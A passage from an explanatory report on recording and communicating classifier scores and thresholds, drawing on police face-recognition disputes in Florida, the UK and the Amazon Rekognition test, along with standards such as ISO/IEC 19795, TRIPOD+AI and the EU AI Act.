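| Coverage, scores or predicted labels outside their usual range | Audit now |
| New model, prompt, database or numerical precision | Revalidate before use |
| New costs | Recalculate the threshold and check accuracy near it |

If the true error rate is still 5%, the audit has about a 95% chance of finding 21 mistakes or fewer. If the rate has risen to 15%, the audit has about an 81% chance of finding at least 40 and is very unlikely to find 21 or fewer. With monthly audits, a system that stays at 5% will still land in the middle range, from 22 to 39 mistakes, about once every 20 months. The 100 abstained documents give a rougher estimate of how often the classifier would have been right, to within about 9 percentage points.

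These figures assume that the documents are independent. Patel and Jung reached a clear verdict in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each sensor frame as a separate case, but in only 5 when they counted each whole recording as one case, which is necessary because the frames are not independent. If a few suppliers send most of the documents, the operators should sample from many suppliers and expect to need more than 300 documents.

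Revalidation doesn't always take a large new calibration set. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a different set of questions, 25 new labelled cases weren't enough to certify any threshold at a 10% limit. Coverage was 28% with 50 cases, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500.

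## Documenting a score and its threshold

An audit compares a system's current error rate with an earlier one, so operators need a record of the original test, the threshold and what the score means. Two disputes about police face matching, one in Florida and one in the UK, show what can happen without such a record.

### The "93% match" in Florida

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon for this in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the city. He sued in June 2026 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (*Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*). The account below comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which contains allegations, not court findings.

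An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, and the investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features". The complaint says the officer treated this as a near-certain identification and repeated it in the application for an arrest warrant. The sergeant allegedly didn't mention how many other people the search had returned, what their scores were or how poor the image was.

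The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon's photograph out of six. The complaint argues that this wasn't independent evidence. A face search returns the people in a database who look most like the suspect, and police choose the other photographs in a lineup to resemble the person the search returned. An innocent person returned by the search will therefore usually look more like the suspect than the others in the lineup do. The officer also omitted from the application the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer, and the fact that licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county.

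The complaint points out that a 93% score doesn't mean a 93% chance that two images show the same person. The score and the actual chance can differ greatly when the database is large. FACES, a face-search system that many Florida police forces share, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in ten million comparisons between different people scored 93% or higher, a search of FACES would return about four photographs of the wrong people.

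It isn't clear which system produced the 93% score. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original lawsuit, said it was FACES. The amended version doesn't name the system and no longer lists the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs FACES, as a defendant. FACES uses Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The Idemia version in the UK tests didn't score in percentages, so those tests can't show what 93% means.

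The Pinellas sheriff's office, which was still a defendant at the time, rejected the claims. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), the office said that its training describes face search as only an investigative tool, that results are "never 'matches'", and that only an officer who made an arrest on that basis is liable. Both Jacksonville agencies declined to comment on the lawsuit, but the complaint quotes an earlier statement in which the Jacksonville Beach police said only prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a case page from June, lists the case as "Filed". The amended complaint, filed on 13 July, asks for a jury trial, damages and new police policies.

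The Pinellas office has a point, because an officer who ignores contrary evidence could misuse even a well-documented score. But the Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that face-search results were "strictly investigative leads", and according to the complaint, the policy didn't say what further evidence an officer needed. The ACLU describes a second case, in which the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called a result an "85% match" and the man spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

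In November 2026, a federal judge in a similar Kentucky case refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective accused of relying on a face match alone (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. That ruling doesn't settle Dillon's case, because the police also had the manager's identification from a lineup. A court may have to decide whether such a lineup counts as corroboration.

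### The UK threshold that lasted a month

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that the Police National Database's face-search system wrongly matched women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month. Council documents obtained by Liberty Investigates show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At the recent rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

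The documents say that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police forces complained that a once effective tactic was now of limited benefit. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, defends the system in its *Summary* (2025) of the test results. It says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, that the police have reissued their guidance, and that the ministry has bought a less biased algorithm. The summary doesn't mention that the police raised the threshold and lowered it again. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial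 recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether the higher threshold was a mistake. The police lost nothing useful if the searches that stopped returning anyone had returned only the wrong people, but they lost at least three-quarters of their good leads if all of those searches had returned the right person. In the laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced true matches by only 8 percentage points, which suggests that many of the lost results were wrong. But real security images are harder to match, so the police may have lost many more true matches. They could have estimated the loss by following up a random sample of the results that the higher threshold removed.

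Liberty Investigates reports that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they now use. The Home Office says only that the "operational setting" finds more than 99% of true matches. In the laboratory tests, thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75 both did so, but 0.70 gave more than twice as many false positives.

### The fields of a validation record

In Florida, a percent sign made a similarity score look like a probability. In the UK, the police changed a threshold twice, and the published documents don't give the error rates for real searches at either setting. A validation record can prevent both problems by keeping the score, the threshold and the test results together.

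| Field | What to write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event scored | What has to be true for an answer to count as right, and who judges it | Reading "looks like the suspect" as "is the suspect" |
| Kind of score and direction | Ranking score, similarity score, conformal p-value or calibrated probability, and whether higher is safer | Treating a rank as a chance, or answering the most doubtful cases |
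| Versions | Model, prompt, calibration map and reference database | Using an old threshold on a new scale |
| Labelled data | Source, dates, number of cases and anything left out | Expecting results from clear photographs to hold for security video |
| Choice of threshold | The rule, the candidates tried and the data used | Trusting an error rate measured on the cases that picked the threshold |
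| Error rates | Coverage, both kinds of error, intervals and subgroup results | Promising "5% error" without saying 5% of what, or overlooking a group with more errors |
| Costs assumed | The cost of a wrong answer and of an abstention | Keeping a threshold after the reason for it has gone |
| Conditions of use | Input quality, mix of cases, database size and what happens after abstention | Using the threshold on cases unlike those in the test |
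| Uses ruled out | Decisions that the score can't support | Using a search result as proof of identity |
| Who may change the threshold | A named role, the evidence needed and who must be told | Lowering the threshold just to get more results |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the record early | Relying on a test of a system that no longer exists |

The entries should be specific enough for someone to check. An officer can't tell from "Use good-quality images" whether to run a search. The amended complaint cites guidance from a US forensic standards body that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. A record could include a minimum based on the images in its own tests, and software could then reject any image below it.

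When someone changes the threshold, the record should keep the old and new values with the error rates for each. Readers may skip a long record, so each result should also include a short note on what the score means, which system produced it, and where to find the full record.

### Two records for the document classifier

The first record below is for the raw scores, with a limit of 10% on error among answered cases. The second is for scores calibrated by isotonic regression and compared with a threshold calculated from costs. Its results come from a second invented sample of 1,000 documents, because a calibration map needs a test on new cases. All intervals and bounds have 95% confidence.

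| Field | Ranking score | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Event scored | The predicted type is the one on which two clerks agreed | The same |
| Kind of score and direction | Raw softmax value. Higher means more likely to be right. A score of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance | Estimated chance that the predicted type is right. Higher is better |
| Versions | Classifier 3.2, no calibration map | Classifier 3.2, calibration map 1.0 |
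| Labelled data | 1,000 random documents from March 2026, including 200 scans | Map: the March documents. Test: 1,000 random documents from April 2026 |
| Choice of threshold | 0.97. The operators listed five thresholds before labelling and tested them from the highest down. 0.97 passed and 0.90 failed | 0.80, from 1 − 2/10, fixed before the April test |
| Coverage | 40% | 60% |
| Error among answered cases | 20 of 400, or 5.0%. Upper bound 7.2% | 52 of 600, or 8.7%. Interval 6.4% to 10.9% |
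| Joint error | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Calibration near the threshold | Not tested | Score 0.85: 180 of 210 right, or 86% (81% to 90%). Score 0.70: 107 of 150 right, or 71% (64% to 79%) |
| Subgroups | Typed: 18 of 360 wrong, upper bound 7.3%. Scans: 2 of 40 wrong, upper bound 14.9% | At score 0.85, typed: 103 of 105 right, or 98%. Scans: 77 of 105 right, or 73% |
| Costs assumed | None | Wrong answer 10, abstention 2 |
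| Conditions of use | Current suppliers, no more than 25% scans, and clerks handle every abstention | The same |
| Uses ruled out | Showing the score as a percentage, predicting the number of mistakes, or promising 10% error on scans alone | Showing a percentage beside a scan, or promising an error rate below 10% |
| Who may change the threshold | The head of data quality, after a new test and notice to the clerks' manager | The same person, by recalculating from new costs and checking accuracy near the new threshold |
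| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or at any revalidation trigger | 30 April 2027, or at any revalidation trigger |

If the penalty for an abstention rises to 4, the operators can use the second record to move the threshold to 0.6, because the April test covers scores on either side of it. In that test, 71% of answers were right at a score of 0.70, and 48% (72 of 150) were right at 0.50. The first record supports only one threshold, so its operators would have to label more documents or accept a weaker guarantee before they could answer band B.

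In the second record, the subgroup results show the grouping loss described earlier, so the operators should fit a separate map for scans. In the first record, typed documents and scans have the same measured error rate of 5%, but 40 scans are too few to show that the true rate for scans is below 10%.

### What existing rules and formats require

No widely used standard covers all of these fields. The five below cover different ones, and only the EU AI Act is itself a law.

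| Rule or format | What it asks for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795, for biometric tests | Error rates, thresholds, test conditions, the people tested and statistical uncertainty | Costs, authority to change the threshold, expiry |
| Model cards | Intended and excluded uses, the threshold and the reason for it, results by group | Authority to change the threshold, expiry |
| TRIPOD+AI, for clinical prediction models | The predicted outcome, dates of the data, calibration, and how the researchers chose any threshold | Control of the threshold after publication |
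| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI devices | Intended use, performance with intervals and by subgroup, and plans for later changes | A fixed format for thresholds and their costs |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Accuracy, limits, results for particular groups, instructions for reading the output, and a record of changes | An explicit duty to state the threshold and its costs |

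ISO/IEC 19795 is a series of international standards for testing biometric systems. Part 1, revised in 2021, covers how to measure and report error rates, and Part 10, published in 2024, covers differences between demographic groups. The standards make test reports comparable but don't set an acceptable error rate. A police force can therefore have a good test report and still choose a threshold against the report's advice.

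Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that developers publish with a model. The template has a place for developers to state which decision thresholds they used and why. Publishing a card is usually voluntary, and many developers leave sections blank or describe the model but not any particular use of it.

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, comes closest to the record needed for a calibrated probability. Researchers who follow it have to define the outcome they predict, say whether the model gives a probability or a class, explain how they chose any threshold, and report performance with confidence intervals. The checklist is for research papers, so a hospital that adopts the model still needs its own record of local results and later changes.

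The FDA's guidance is the most detailed on changes, although it isn't binding. Under its final December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what harm each could do. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could, for example, allow a new threshold within a stated range if sensitivity stays above a fixed minimum. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds recommendations on subgroup results and on how to monitor devices in use.

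Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give users instructions that state its intended purpose, its expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Annex IV lists the technical documents the provider must keep, including design choices, test data, signed and dated test reports, and changes over the system's lifetime. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but a provider could do this without telling users how to choose an operating threshold.

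These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including many used in policing, hiring and credit. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary invoice classifier probably isn't high-risk, so its operators would keep a record for their own benefit.

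### Amazon's threshold and the 2018 dispute

Suppliers also publish advice on thresholds, but users may never see it. Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, returns face matches with a similarity of at least 80% by default. For law enforcement, Amazon's documentation recommends a threshold of 99% or higher and human review. Amazon suspended police use of its face comparison in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

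The advice became controversial in July 2018, when the ACLU used Rekognition at its default threshold to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 39% of those 28 but about 20% of Congress.

Matt Wood, then an Amazon executive, replied that a threshold of 80% suits tasks such as recognising objects, but not identifying people in police work. Amazon repeated the comparison with about 850,000 faces and a threshold of 99%, and reported no false matches. The larger database makes this result more impressive. The ACLU's false match rate was 28 / 535, or 5.2% per search. With 34 times as many faces, the 80% threshold would give about 1.8 false matches per search, if the two databases were otherwise alike.

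Amazon's reply was right about the threshold, but with no false matches in 535 searches, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 0.56%, or about 1 in 180. The test also didn't measure how many true matches a 99% threshold would miss in poor security images, a problem UK police later complained about.

The ACLU had good reason to test the default threshold, because many users never change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold and that its officers looked at the top candidates whatever their scores. A supplier could prevent this by requiring users to enter the intended use and a threshold before their first search. Amazon has since published a "service card" for face matching that describes intended uses and test results, but customers still have to test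 the system on their own images.

### Wording a score on a screen

Most people who act on a score will see only the screen, so the wording there matters more than the full record. Even a correct probability can mislead if it appears without the event it refers to. The label "85% confident" is at least as ambiguous as "30% chance of rain tomorrow", which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities to interpret in 2005. New York was the only city where a majority chose the correct meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Many people elsewhere thought it would rain for 30% of the day or in 30% of the area.

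Readers can also misinterpret a score that is expressed in words. Budescu and colleagues studied readers in 24 countries in 2014, using terms from climate reports such as "very likely", which the reports define as a probability above 90%. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the reports intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words. This supports showing both, as long as the number is a probability.

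Users respond to confidence scores, but their decisions don't always improve. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. They followed the model more often when its confidence score was high, but their predictions were no more accurate overall. One likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Clerks may therefore need extra help with doubtful documents, such as access to the original paper.

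The wording of a language model's answer can affect readers as much as a number does. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. They agreed with its answers less often, and got more questions right, when the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence reduced both problems. Readers may therefore trust a long, assured explanation more than a calibrated percentage shown beside it.

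For the document classifier and a face search, the screen could read as follows.

| Score | Misleading | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability, 0.85 | "85% confident" | "Invoice. In tests, about 85 of 100 documents with this score were labelled correctly." |
| Ranking score, 0.80 | "80% sure" | "Needs checking. The classifier's suggestion is 'invoice'." |
| Face similarity, 0.82 | "82% match" | "Possible lead, 1 of 12 candidates. The score measures resemblance, not the chance that this is the same person." |

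Until scans have their own calibration map, the screen shouldn't show the first message beside them.

A score can still influence an examiner when it is hidden if the screen lists candidates in score order. Dror and colleagues showed this with fingerprint searches in 2012. They gave 23 examiners candidate lists from a computer search, having secretly moved the true match to different positions. The examiners missed more true matches near the bottom of the list and made more false identifications near the top. An operator who wants an independent check can show the candidates in random order and reveal the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision.
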